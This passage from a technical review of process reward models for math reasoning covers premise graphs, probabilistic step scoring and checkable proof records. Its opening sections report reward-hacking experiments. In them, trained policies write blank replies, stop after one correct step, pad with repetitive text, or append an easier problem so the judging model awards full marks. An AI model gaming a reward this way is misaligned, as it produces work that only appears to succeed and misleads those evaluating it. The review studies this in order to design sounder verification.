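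Scores from a second PRM, Math-Shepherd's, provide some evidence that VeriGate reduces exploitation. Always training on the product gave solutions that scored 0.51 with the Qwen PRM but 0.03 with Math-Shepherd's, so the high score was largely specific to the PRM used in training. VeriGate's solutions scored 0.20 and 0.14. The paper interprets this as a sign of better reasoning, but both policies got fewer than 2% of the answers right in this comparison, so the only evidence of better reasoning is the score from a fairly weak PRM.

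### Training the PRM without human labels

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (May 2026) changes the PRM instead of limiting its use. The researchers trained two PRMs from the same 14-billion-parameter model on the same PRM800K solutions. The supervised PRM learned from human step labels, and the unsupervised one from the model's own judgements of the steps. They then used each PRM as the reward for three Qwen policies, with PURE's minimum method.

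Training on the supervised PRM alone collapsed within 50 iterations for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and after several hundred for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. With the unsupervised PRM, both policies completed all 532 iterations without any sign of reward hacking. The smaller policy averaged 47.3% on three sets of problems, compared with 43.2% when trained with answer checks, and the larger one averaged 54.3%, compared with 52.6%.

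The third policy, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, exploited both PRMs. With the supervised PRM, it began to write blank or nearly blank replies at about iteration 30. With the unsupervised PRM, exploitation began at about iteration 100 and was milder. The policy wrote one correct step and stopped. Asked for the sum of the values of n with |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote only that either 2n − 7 = 3 or 2n − 7 = −3. The PRM gave that step a score of 0.99. The step was correct, so more accurate judgements of correctness would not have prevented this.

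To test whether the labels or the training method made the difference, the team used the unsupervised PRM to label the data, then trained a new PRM on those labels with ordinary supervised training. With the new PRM, the policy wrote its whole solution as one long step instead of giving blank replies. The human labels therefore seem to have caused the blank replies, though the experiment does not identify which feature of the labels was responsible.

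Cheng and colleagues called reward hacking inevitable when a PRM is the only reward, and recommended answer checks on about a tenth of the problems. The two successful Qwen2.5-Math policies count against the first claim, at least over 532 iterations. In the newer experiments, the supervised PRM led to hacking in all three policies even with the recommended checks, and in one run the hacking started earlier with the checks than without them. The checks probably covered too few problems. Blank replies earned about 0.65 from the PRM on every problem, while a right answer earned an extra 1 on only one problem in ten, or at most 0.1 on average.

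A policy can exploit its reward and still answer correctly. In one of the runs by Cheng and colleagues that combined answer checks with double-weighted step scores, the policy began to write very long, repetitive solutions with correct answers. The answer checks rewarded these solutions, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Judging the whole solution

A PRM that reads the complete solution before judging it can account for what is missing. Rahman and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter PRM to write out a check of each step and then state whether the final answer is correct. In their main experiment, the reward came only from that final judgment, and it counted only if the solution contained exactly one marked answer with nothing after it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with this reward averaged 47.4% on six problem sets, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from the known answers.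 Averaging over 16 attempts at each problem instead of one gives a similar gap, 45.1% to 41.4%.

Without the format rules, the policy learned to attempt the problem and then add a different, easier problem that it could solve. The PRM gave full marks based on the added problem, while accuracy on the original problems fell almost to zero.

This is the strongest case for using a learned PRM as the only reward, but the reward is closer to a model's judgement of the outcome than to a set of step scores. The team also tried using the individual step verdicts to cancel the reward for steps marked wrong in approved solutions and the penalty for steps marked correct in rejected ones. On three of the sets, this raised average accuracy from 41.1% to 44.0%. But without a penalty on the number of steps, the policy again learned to write longer and longer solutions, until the PRM missed most of their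 errors.

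## What a step score leaves out: premises and dependencies

A step score records how good a step is but not which premises it depends on. The table labels each step of the shopping solution in two ways, each with a single number, and then lists the step's premises.

| Step | Wrong from the first error on | Correct in itself | Premises | Verdict from the links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 | 1 | 1 | The problem | Sound |
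| 2. The notebooks cost 2 × 5 = 12 | 0 | 0 | The problem | Native error |
| 3. She buys 6 items | 0 | 1 | The problem | Sound but unused |
| 4. The total is 12 + 12 = 24 | 0 | 1 | Steps 1 and 2 | Inherited error |
| 5. The change is 26 | 0 | 1 | Step 4 and the problem | Inherited error |

Marking everything from the first error on as wrong means that step 3, "She buys 6 items", is marked wrong along with 2 × 5 = 12, even though the number of items doesn't depend on what the notebooks cost. Judging each step on its own marks step 3 correct, but it also marks the false total and the false change correct, because 12 + 12 is 24 and 50 − 24 is 26.

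Another number could record whether each claim is true, giving 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. Together with correctness in itself, that would sort these five steps properly. But a true claim can still lack support. If the solution went on to say that the total is even, the claim would be true, since the correct total, 22, is also even, but it would rest on the false total of 24. The extra number also doesn't show that the error in step 4 came from step 2 rather than step 1.

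The dependency graph contains this information. Besides the arrows that start at the problem, it has arrows from step 1 to step 4, from step 2 to step 4 and from step 4 to step 5. Following the arrows forward from a native error leads to every later step it may have affected. An error in step 2 may affect steps 4 and 5, so a repair has to redo only steps 2, 4 and 5: 2 × 5 = 10, 12 + 10 = 22 and 50 − 22 = 28. No arrow leaves step 3, so if the error had been there, only that step would have needed repair.

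The saving is small here but grows with the length of the proof. Suppose a proof has 40 steps, the error is in step 5, and only three later steps depend on that step, directly or indirectly. The graph limits the repair to those 4 steps, whereas starting again from the error means redoing 36.

### Equal scores, different graphs

Two solutions can have identical step scores but need very different repairs. The scores below are invented and assume a PRM that judges each step on its own merits.

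| Step score | Solution P | Solution Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 | The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 |
| 0.1 | The notebooks cost 2 × 5 = 12 | She buys 4 + 2 = 7 items |
| 0.9 | The total is 12 + 12 = 24 | The total is 12 + 2 × 5 = 22 |
| 0.9 | The change is 50 − 24 = 26 | The change is 50 − 22 = 28 |

The minimum, the product and the last score are the same for both solutions, so none of the usual rules ranks one above the other. In P, the total depends on the wrong step, and the answer depends on the total. In Q, no later step uses the wrong one, and deleting it leaves a sound solution. A PRM that estimates value would score Q higher, because P leads to a wrong answer, but it would not show which step to repair.

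Real solutions differ in the same way. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) extracted graphs of claims from models' reasoning on grid puzzles. In two successful attempts by Qwen3 235B at the same puzzle, one graph is a compact line of deduction and the other spreads over many side claims. Their measure of how concentrated a graph is had almost no correlation with text length across solved puzzles (−0.05) and a moderate correlation with the share of claims that were correct (0.33). Length and final answers therefore do not fully describe how the model reasoned, though this comparison did not include step scores from a PRM.

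### Does a PRM track premises internally?

A PRM receives the problem and every step so far, so it could internally detect that step 4 depends on a faulty step 2 and lower both scores. Whether PRMs do this is an empirical question. Even if they do, the scores would not identify the faulty premise, though that might not matter to someone who only wants to rank solutions.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed or changed parts of the input and measured how far the score moved. Their main tests used the last-step score from a Skywork PRM with 1.5 billion parameters. Deleting the question generally moved the score least. Deleting the second half of the steps tended to move it more, and deleting all the working except the final answer moved it most. When the solution was left alone, swapping in a different question had a moderate effect,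 and replacing the numbers in the original question had the largest.

The PRM could also choose among solutions without seeing the question. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy averaged 64.4% on four sets of problems with one attempt per problem. Using the PRM to choose among 16 attempts raised this to 66.5%, or to 66.1% with the question deleted. With 4 attempts, the averages were 66.2% with the question and 65.3% without it. These differences are small partly because the PRM added only about two points even with the question. At 4 attempts, deleting the question removed half of that gain.

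Changing the numbers moved the score much more than removing the question did, as in Tiwari and colleagues' tests. This is consistent with a PRM that lowers a step's score for contradictions but not for missing support. Without the question, the step "The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12" is unsupported but doesn't contradict anything.

The links between steps are harder to test by deletion. Deleting the first half of the steps changed the PRM's ranking of solutions much more than deleting the question did, so the score depends on earlier steps. But this removes both the steps that later steps use and those they don't. A sharper test would take solutions in which step 4 uses step 2 but not step 3, delete step 2 from some and step 3 from others, and check whether step 4's score falls only when step 2 is missing.

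### Recovering the links with PARC

Ordinary solutions rarely state their premises in full, so someone has to reconstruct them. (Some formats make the policy declare them as it writes.) Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, give this job to a language model. Their method, PARC, defines the premises of step sᵢ as a set Pᵢ of earlier steps with two properties:

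- **Verifiability:** Pᵢ is enough to check the step, so F(sᵢ | Pᵢ) = 1.
- **Minimality:** Pᵢ is no longer enough if any member sⱼ is missing, so F(sᵢ | Pᵢ without sⱼ) = 0.

Here F is 1 if the given material is enough to check the step and 0 otherwise. For step 4 of the shopping solution, steps 1 and 2 together satisfy both verifiability and minimality. Step 2 alone fails verifiability because the cost of the pens is missing. Steps 1, 2 and 3 together fail minimality because step 4 can be checked without step 3. F depends on whether a step can be checked, not on whether it is correct, so wrong steps have premises too.

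The definition is not fully exact, because F depends on who checks the step. Someone with the original problem could check the total by recomputing both costs, without using any earlier steps. A step can also have several minimal sets if the solution derives the same fact twice. If one derivation is wrong and the other right, whether the step counts as an inherited error depends on which set is chosen.

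The method has three stages:

1. For each step, a language model receives the solution so far and lists the step's premises.
2. The model looks for mathematical errors in the step alone, then for logical conflicts between the step and its premises. Either makes the step a native error.
3. A program follows the links. If a step passed stage 2 but has an incorrect premise, the program marks it as an inherited error.

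In the shopping solution, step 4 passes the second stage because 12 + 12 is 24. The program then finds that step 4's premise, step 2, is wrong, and marks step 4 as an inherited error. It marks step 5 the same way because step 5 depends on step 4.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tried asking models about every pair of steps separately. This takes 190 questions for a 20-step solution, and it generally worked worse. The models often listed indirect premises as direct ones. For example, a model might list step 2 as a direct premise of step 5 when step 5 depends on step 2 only through step 4.

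The team tested the main version on solutions to four sets of mathematics problems, with reference labels from OpenAI's o1-preview. Two authors checked 71 of the labels by hand and disagreed with 4 on premises and 5 on errors. Three larger models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o, found between 89% and 98% of the true premises, depending on the model and the problem set. Between 69% and 86% of the premises they listed were correct. Qwen2.5 7B found only 60% to 73% of the true premises.

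Mukherjee and colleagues prioritize finding all the premises over avoiding extra ones, because a missing premise can make a step impossible to check, while an extra one only adds text. That is right for the second stage, but an extra premise can do harm in the third. If step 2 were wrongly listed as a premise of step 3, "She buys 6 items" would be classified as an inherited error.

The paper reports that checking steps against their premises improved error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points over giving the model the whole solution so far. However, Llama 3.1 8B did worse on MATH, falling from 60.2% to 54.9%. The next table breaks down the results on GSM8K solutions with wrong answers. A step counts as identified only if the method assigns it to the right class.

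| Model and context | Correct steps identified (%) | Native errors identified (%) | Inherited errors identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 96.8 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 95.8 | 48.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2 | 55.1 | 44.9 |

PARC improves most on inherited errors, though it misclassifies more correct steps. The comparison favours PARC on inherited errors because a program applies the definition. With the whole solution as context, the model had to recognise these errors itself, and calling one a plain error counted as a mistake. PARC also splits the judgement into separate questions, so its gain on native errors may come partly from these narrower questions, not only from removing irrelevant steps.

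Better premise links would add little in this setting. When the team replaced the model's own premises with the reference ones, accuracy stayed about the same for Llama 3.1 70B and rose by at most about 3.5 points for GPT-4o. Finding errors was harder, especially those that models make naturally. With the whole solution as context, GPT-4o classified 53.8% of steps correctly in naturally wrong GSM8K solutions and 75.3% in solutions where the team had inserted an error. Benchmarks built from inserted flaws, such as PRMBench, may therefore overstate how well scorers detect errors.

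### When the whole solution is better context

*Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against cutting the context down to minimal premises. In this method, a language model checks a solution one part at a time, premises before conclusions, and stops at the first error. A part can be a single calculation or a whole paragraph. For ProcessBench, each part was a paragraph, and the model was given all the earlier paragraphs that had passed.

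| Model | Set | Whole solution at once (F1) | PARC (F1) | Paragraph by paragraph (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 47.3 | 47.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 34.6 | 43.3 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | GSM8K | 75.6 | 74.1 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MATH | 60.7 | 66.5 | 75.2 |

Fang and colleagues argue that extracting minimal premises from loosely written text is too fragile, and that including everything is safer. PARC's code was not available, so its figures come from published replies to reviewers, and small differences in set-up may matter.

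These results support part of the case for PRMs that read all the preceding text. A judge can find the first error without explicit links, and may do better without them. But ProcessBench tests only whether the judge can find the first error. Because the method stops there, the judge has already accepted every paragraph in the context and never has to assess a step that follows from a false one. In the shopping solution, it would stop at step 2 without classifying steps 3 to 5. The experiment also uses the paragraphs in text order rather than a real dependency graph.

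Minimal context worked very well in another test, where the premises were obvious. A program added neighbouring numbers, then neighbouring sums, and so on until one number was left. Eight starting numbers give 28 additions, and half of the cases had one altered digit. Qwen2.5 72B scored an F1 of 49.5 when it checked everything in one pass and 98.1 when it saw one addition at a time.

### Averaging over doubtful premises with ARES

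Inherited errors are harder to judge. If the judge treats every earlier step as given, 12 + 12 = 24 looks fine. If it uses only the original facts, it may have to redo a long derivation in a single step. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise called ARES, which relies on earlier steps as premises only to the extent that it has judged them sound.

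ARES needs a judge E(P, H) that estimates the probability that premises P support claim H. The given facts are C₁, …, Cₙ and the steps are Cₙ₊₁, Cₙ₊₂, and so on. A list α of zeros and ones records which earlier claims hold, and C(α) is the set of those claims. The score of step k is

τₖ = Σ Pr[α] · E( C(α), Cₙ₊ₖ ),

where the sum runs over every possible list α. The method builds the probabilities step by step. Each given fact holds with a probability fixed in advance, usually 1. Each step then holds with the probability that the judge assigns to it, given the earlier claims that hold in that list.

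Suppose that the judge is certain of step 1 and gives step 2 a probability of 0.10. It gives the total of 24 a probability of 0.95 if both costs are among the premises. If step 2 is missing, the given facts lead to 22, so the judge gives the total 0. The score of step 4 is then

0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.095.

If the judge accepts the change of 26 with probability 0.95 when step 4 holds and never otherwise, step 5 scores 0.95 × 0.095, or about 0.09. Step 3 needs only the given facts, so it might score 0.95 even if the notebook calculation is wrong. ARES thus separates the sound step 3 from the unsound steps after it without building a dependency graph.

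The scores do not separate errors a step introduces from errors it inherits. Step 2 introduces an error and scores 0.10, while step 4 only inherits one and scores 0.095. One could separate them by asking the judge to score each step again, assuming every earlier step is true. Step 4 would then rise to 0.95, and step 2 would stay at 0.10.

The sum has a term for every combination of earlier claims. With five given facts and four earlier steps, step 5 already has 2⁹ = 512. ARES therefore samples combinations at random and averages the judge's answers. For a solution with m steps,

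N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

samples are enough to bring every estimate within ε of its exact value, with probability at least 1 − δ. With ten steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, that means 265 samples per step. Allowing an error of 0.4 reduces this to 17 and made little difference on two of the four test sets. This is the guarantee in the paper's title, and it covers only the sampling. If the judge believes that 2 × 5 = 12, ARES will estimate the wrong score very precisely.

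The table compares ARES with two other ways of using the same model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge steps. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for sound and unsound steps. DeltaBench contains long reasoning by language models. ClaimTrees is an artificial set of logical derivations that the team built to contain inherited errors.

| Method | PRMBench | DeltaBench | ClaimTrees |
|---|---|---|---|
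| ARES | 64.0 | 70.8 | 90.3 |
| Each step against all earlier claims | 59.6 | 69.9 | 49.1 |
| Whole solution judged at once | 64.3 | 38.1 | 62.8 |

One ClaimTrees example shows why the last column differs so much. The given rules allow a move from SG to C6, but none allows a move from AZ to SG. The solution uses an invented rule to get from AZ to SG, then correctly applies the given rule to reach C6. Both alternative methods catch the invented rule but give the move to C6 a score of 1, because SG is already in the text. ARES gives that move a 0. On derivations of up to 50 steps, ARES stayed at 89 or above, while the other methods fell to between 30 and 40.

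On the two natural sets, ARES has little or no advantage over the better alternative. You et al. explain that inherited errors are less common there and that the labels do not always record them. The whole-prefix approach therefore seems adequate for finding the first error in a solution but poor for deciding which later steps are still sound. ARES also needs a competent judge. With the small model Qwen3-4B as the judge, it scored 49.8 on DeltaBench, below the 57.9 from judging each step against the given facts alone.

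### Unused steps and wrong links

A graph also shows which steps contribute nothing. *DAG-Math*, by Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), has models write each step with its justification, premises and conclusion. It calls a solution logically closed if every step except the final answer serves as a premise for a later step. The shopping solution fails this test because no later step uses step 3. On AIME 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer in 52.4% of attempts, but only 17.0% of attempts were both right and logically closed. With the model's thinking mode on, the figures were 64.0% and 35.9%.

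The paper calls a closed solution with a right answer "perfect reasoning", which is too strong. A solution can fail the test because of one harmless remark, and it can pass even if it contains errors. The earlier solution with two cancelling errors, 2 × 5 = 12 and 12 + 12 = 22, would count as perfect if it also stated the cost of the pens, because later steps would then use every line and the answer is right. The measure helps find digressions, but someone still has to check the steps for errors.

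All of this depends on the links between steps being right, and models can get them wrong even when they are given the steps. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) tested nine models on questions that require combining several facts, such as finding a person's birthplace and then that town's river. The main set, MuSiQue, has 2,417 questions with reference graphs. In the easiest setting, the models received every sub-question and its answer and only had to mark which sub-questions depended on which. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced the whole graph for 98.6% of questions, GPT-5 for 96.7% and Llama 3.1 70B for 77.8%.

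Llama's most common mistake, on 19.2% of questions, was to replace a correct link with a shortcut, often straight to the final question. In the shopping solution, this would replace the arrow from step 4 to step 5 with one from step 2 to step 5. If someone later found a mistake in step 4, the graph would wrongly show step 5 as unaffected. The two smallest models left out a link into the final question in about 46% of cases, partly because they copied the example in the prompt.

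Building the graph from scratch was harder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 89% of the reference links, GPT-5 81% and Llama 3.1 70B 61%. On questions with four steps, Llama recovered only 34%, often because it merged or skipped steps. Some of these graphs may have been reasonable alternatives to the reference, since a question can have more than one good breakdown.

Liu, Fu and Wu also measured how wrong links affect answers. They had Llama answer each sub-question several times and used the graph to combine the results into a final answer and a confidence score. On 446 questions where Llama's own graph was valid in form but differed from the reference, using its links lowered the answers' F1 from 65.7 to 59.9. When the graph was only part of the prompt, wrong links made almost no difference (62.2 to 62.0), but even correct links in the prompt had helped little in the full test. With correct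 links, the method could also help find the source of an error. Among questions with a wrong final answer, the least certain intermediate step was the first native error 70% of the time.

These questions are simpler in structure than most mathematics, and links in long reasoning are probably less reliable. Berdoz and colleagues inspected 200 inferences that their system had extracted from puzzle solutions and found 75.5% fully correct, counting an inference as a failure if it missed even one premise. If failures were independent, a path of five inferences would be fully correct only about 25% of the time. Links from a language model are good enough to direct a person's attention, but a program that uses them to discard or reward steps needs some protection against mistakes.

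### Premises that come from an image

Some premises come from an image rather than from the problem's text or an earlier step. In a geometry problem, a step may rely on a radius that the policy misread from the diagram, and a low step score doesn't show whether the error was in the reasoning or in reading the diagram. *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) introduces EVPV-PRM, a PRM that checks such premises separately. The policy must state which visual fact, if any, each step relies on. Another model extracts a list of facts from the image once, and a matching procedure gives each of the policy's M visual claims a support score pⱼ between 0 and 1.

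The system combines these into one reliability score for the whole solution,

r = exp( (1/M) Σ ln(ε + pⱼ) ),

where ε is a tiny constant. This is roughly a geometric mean, so one unsupported claim lowers it a great deal. Four claims with support of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.69 but an r of about 0.44.

Step rewards run from −1 to 1. For steps that rely on the image, the system multiplies the reward by

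α(r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(r − t))),

where t is a threshold and b sets how sharp the change is. With invented values of t = 0.6 and b = 10, an r of 0.44 gives a factor of about 0.17, so a reward of 0.8 shrinks to about 0.13. A penalty of −0.8 shrinks to about −0.13 as well. An unsupported visual premise therefore does not count as an error. It moves the reward towards neutral, which makes sense if the score itself has become untrustworthy, but it also protects a step that is wrong for some other reason.

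On VisualProcessBench, which has step labels for problems with images, EVPV-PRM had a macro-F1 of 67.5, compared with 62.0 for an earlier PRM, VisualPRM. The improvement probably comes from the extracted facts, which the PRM also receives as evidence. Without them the score fell to 62.1, and with their structure scrambled it fell to 59.8, so wrong premises lowered the score more than missing ones did. The factor α can hardly explain the improvement, because the test counts a step as correct when its reward is above zero, and α is always positive, so it never changes a reward's sign.

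The factor can affect best-of-8 search, where the size of each reward matters. In this search, EVPV-PRM raised a 38-billion-parameter policy's average accuracy on six sets of problems from 45.4% to 55.2%, while VisualPRM raised it to 50.7%. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, the two PRMs were almost level, at 41.7% and 41.4%.

EVPV-PRM records whether a step uses the image but not which earlier steps it uses. Suppose a policy misreads a radius of 2 as 3 in one step and computes an area of 9π in the next. If it declares a visual premise only for the first step, the area keeps its full reward, because the system doesn't record that the area depends on the radius. Because the system uses a single reliability score, one misread label also weakens the rewards of every other step that relies on the image, including those that read it correctly.

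## What a checkable representation must contain

A program needs more than premise links to test a solution. Each further requirement prevents a particular kind of error from slipping through.

### Claims, premises and rules

A program can test a claim only if the claim has one fixed meaning. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that asks how many pennies Melanie has after she starts with 10 quarters and 17 pennies and her parents give her 27 and 19 more pennies. ChatGPT took "pennies" to mean cents and converted the quarters, so it used a starting count of 267 instead of 17. The later steps followed from this reading, and the team's checker, a language model reading the same English, missed the mistake. A record that kept coins and cents as separate quantities would have let a program detect it.

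The record must also list the premises behind each claim. In another of the team's examples, it rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April. ChatGPT correctly calculated 0.46 inches for April but cited only the second fact, which isn't enough to determine the amount. The record must also give the source of each premise. A fact from the problem needs no proof, but an earlier step must pass its own check before it can be used as a premise. If a premise has no source, the model may have made it up.

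A step needs to name its rule or calculation, even though Z3 can test whether a claim follows from its premises without one, because that test misses two problems. The claim "the change is 28" follows from the facts of the shopping problem in a single leap, so the test would pass it even if the writer had guessed. The test also passes any claim if the premises contradict each other. If the notebooks cost both 10 and 12 in the premises, no choice of values makes all the premises true, so Z3 returns "unsat" even for a change of 1,000. Naming the rule or calculation exposes both problems because the claim must then match its result, and multiplying 2 by 5, for example, can only give 10.

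*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) runs the two tests separately on logic puzzles. Each step in its format, PROOF-R1, lists its premises, one conclusion and one rule. An earlier format, PRoSFI, has the same fields (*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, 2026). Before any training on the PROOF-R1 format, about 50% of the steps that Llama 3.1 8B wrote followed from their premises, but only 9% passed the rule test. Part of this gap arises because the rule test rejects any step that relies on an earlier step that failed it.

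### Temporary assumptions

Some true conclusions rest on false lines. Here is a proof by contradiction that Ana's change is not 26:

1. Suppose that the change is 26.
2. Then the total is 50 − 26 = 24.
3. The pens cost 12, so the notebooks cost 24 − 12 = 12.
4. But two notebooks at 5 each cost 10, which contradicts line 3.
5. So the change is not 26.

The proof is valid, although the actual total is 22. Line 2 holds only under the assumption in line 1. If the record were a plain list of claims, a later step could cite the total of 24 as a fact, so the record has to mark where each temporary assumption begins and ends.

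*ReasoningFlow* (2026) describes two other common uses of temporary assumptions. To prove "if p then q", one assumes p and derives q. To prove r from "p or q", one derives r under the assumption p, and again under the assumption q. *Generative Logic* (2025), which presents a rule-based reasoning program, gives the usual rule for all of these. Lines under an assumption may use earlier lines from outside it, but lines outside may not use the lines under it. If B follows under the assumption A, only "if A then B" can be used outside it. Ending an assumption this way is called discharging it.

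A proof by cases must also show that the cases cover every possibility. Dividing both sides of x² = 2x by x gives x = 2, but it leaves out the case x = 0. NDL, the small proof language in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, requires a premise stating that at least one of the cases holds. One example proof first establishes "A or not A", then derives the conclusion from A and again from not A.

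### The goal and everything the answer relies on

A solution can be valid and still not answer the question. If Ana's solution stops at "the total is 22", every step is correct, but the total is not the answer to the question. The record therefore has to state the goal, and the last claim has to match it. A fixed goal would also have stopped a policy that Rahman and colleagues studied from adding an easier problem and solving that instead.

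A program can follow the premise links from the final claim back to the given facts. PROOF-R1 uses this to separate the steps that support the answer from the ones that don't. *Generative Logic* applies a similar test to premises. If a proof leaves a premise unused, the program does not register the theorem in that form, because the proof has established a stronger theorem that doesn't need the premise. Neither test makes a proof concise. Aryal estimated how much shorter proofs could be if each repeated piece were proved once and reused. OpenAI's Lean proofs achieved 31% of the possible reduction, compared with 73% for mathlib.

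Every claim that the answer depends on needs a test, including those that people usually leave unsaid. For example, the shopping solution assumes that Ana buys nothing else. *LogicTrack* (2026) includes such claims by splitting each step into its context, an explanation and a conclusion. The explanation states background knowledge that the step needs, such as "a father is a parent". A solver can then test whether the conclusion follows, but a judge has to assess whether the background knowledge is sound.

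An answer can remain unproved even when a high percentage of its steps pass. If 19 of 20 pass, for example, the answer may depend entirely on the one that failed.

### Checkers, verdicts and failure reports

If the checker is as complicated as the model that wrote the solution, its verdicts are just as hard to trust, and a model that checks its own work may repeat its own mistake. A simple checker is easier to inspect and to compare with others. Zhang, Mao and colleagues compared checkers on 31,588 steps from three versions of Qwen2.5 7B. The solvers Z3 and cvc5 agreed on all 30,934 steps for which they both reached a verdict. Z3 accepted 18,734 of these steps, and the proof assistant Isabelle built its own proof for each of those.

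The verdict should distinguish a false claim from one that merely lacks support. This requires two tests. The first checks whether the premises can be true while the claim is false, and the second checks whether the premises and the claim can both be true.

| Can the premises hold without the claim? | Can the premises hold with the claim? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The claim follows |
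| Yes | No | The premises refute the claim |
| Yes | Yes | The premises do not settle the claim |
| No | No | The premises contradict each other |

A claim that the notebooks cost 12 is refuted by a price of 5 and a quantity of 2. A claim that the change is 28 is true, but it is unsettled if the only premise is the payment of 50. The writer should correct the first claim and look for missing premises for the second. The solver may also fail to answer one of the questions, and that failure neither proves nor refutes the claim.

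PROOF-R1 checks only whether each step follows from its cited premises. The Z3 solver found that 12,200 of the 31,588 steps did not follow, but this count includes both false and unsupported claims. Another 654 steps never reached the solver, mostly because a formula was unreadable or a cited premise did not exist.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) explains that a score for support alone is not enough because it cannot show contradictions. In an invented example, a medical recommendation scores 95% for support even though the drug's label contradicts one of the recommendation's claims about the patient's kidney function.

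Finally, a failed check should produce a report that names the step, the test it failed and the premises involved. A writer who reads "Step 2 gives 12, but 2 × 5 is 10" knows what to fix, but would have to reread everything if the report were only "Invalid".

### The shopping solution as a record

The record below contains the facts from the problem (F), the background knowledge (B) and the five steps (S). Its goal is the value of the change. It has no temporary assumptions, so every line has the same scope.

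| Line | Claim | Premises | Source or rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Price of a pen = 3 | – | Problem | Given |
| F2 | Price of a notebook = 5 | – | Problem | Given |
| F3 | Pens bought = 4 | – | Problem | Given |
| F4 | Notebooks bought = 2 | – | Problem | Given |
| F5 | Payment = 50 | – | Problem | Given |
| B1 | Total = cost of pens + cost of notebooks | – | Background | Given |
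| B2 | Change = payment − total | – | Background | Given |
| S1 | Cost of pens = 12 | F1, F3 | Multiply | Follows |
| S2 | Cost of notebooks = 12 | F2, F4 | Multiply | Refuted |
| S3 | Items bought = 6 | F3, F4 | Add | Follows |
| S4 | Total = 24 | S1, S2, B1 | Add | Not established |
| S5 | Change = 26 | S4, F5, B2 | Subtract | Not established |

The checker works down the table and keeps a list of accepted claims, which at first contains only the given lines. It multiplies 3 by 4, gets 12 and accepts S1. For S2 it gets 10 instead of 12 and rejects the claim. It accepts S3. The addition in S4 is correct, but S4 cites S2, which is not on the list, so the checker cannot accept it. It also cannot accept S5, which depends on S4.

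The last claim matches the goal, so the checker follows the links back from S5. They lead through S4 to S1 and S2, but not to S3. The report would read, "S2 is wrong because 2 × 5 is 10, not 12. S4 and S5 depend on it. S3 is unused."

Zhang, Mao and colleagues prove by induction that checking one line at a time is enough to establish the answer. The first accepted step on the path relies only on given lines, so it follows from them. Each later step relies only on given lines and on steps already shown to follow from them, so it follows from them too. This includes the last step, which is the answer.

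The proof holds only if the given lines do not contradict each other, no step relies on itself or on a later step, and the software works correctly. The formal claims must also match the meaning of the problem, because the checker cannot detect a mistranslation. Koomullil calls this kind of checking computational verification and distinguishes it from semantic verification, which would establish that a claim is true of the world. His system lists the assumptions behind each result so that a reader can reject them.

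### Natural Program

In Natural Program, a format that Ling and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model reasons in ordinary English and cites the premises for each step. It first copies the facts from the problem into a numbered list. It then starts each step with a label such as "#6 (by #1 #4)", which means step 6 relies on lines 1 and 4. The last step must also cite the question.

The checker is a language model, and in most of the tests it is the same GPT-3.5 that wrote the solution. It receives one step and the premises that step cites, and answers yes or no. The system runs this check three times per step and takes the majority result. It discards any solution with a failed step, then chooses the final answer by majority vote among the remaining solutions.

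Each of the six test sets had 50 valid and 50 faulty solutions.

| What the model checks | Valid solutions accepted (%) | Faulty solutions caught (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution at once | 97 | 7 | 52 |
| One step, with all earlier lines | 66 | 48 | 57 |
| One step, with cited premises only | 85 | 54 | 69 |

GPT-3.5 approved nearly everything when it read whole solutions. Showing it only the cited premises, along with a worked example of checking, helped considerably, but without the example the average fell to 53%. On one set, where the model joins the last letters of several words, the average was only 51%. Ling and colleagues suggest this is because each step there depends on all the earlier ones.

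Discarding the failed solutions slightly lowered final-answer accuracy, because some of them had right answers but faulty reasoning, like the one that cited the wrong premise for April's rainfall. That loss is acceptable to someone who wants sound solutions.

The format leaves much to the model's judgement. The claims stay in English, the steps don't specify a rule, and the model may use common knowledge that the record doesn't state, such as the number of days in November. The system counted a "not applicable" reply from the checker as a yes, so a claim could pass without support.

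### Typed Chain-of-Thought

*Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) takes a more formal approach, based on the Curry–Howard correspondence between proofs and programs. In programming, a type states what kind of value an expression has, such as a number or a piece of text. The correspondence treats a proposition as a type and a proof as a program that produces a value of that type. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Checking a proof then means checking that the types in a program fit together, which is how Lean works.

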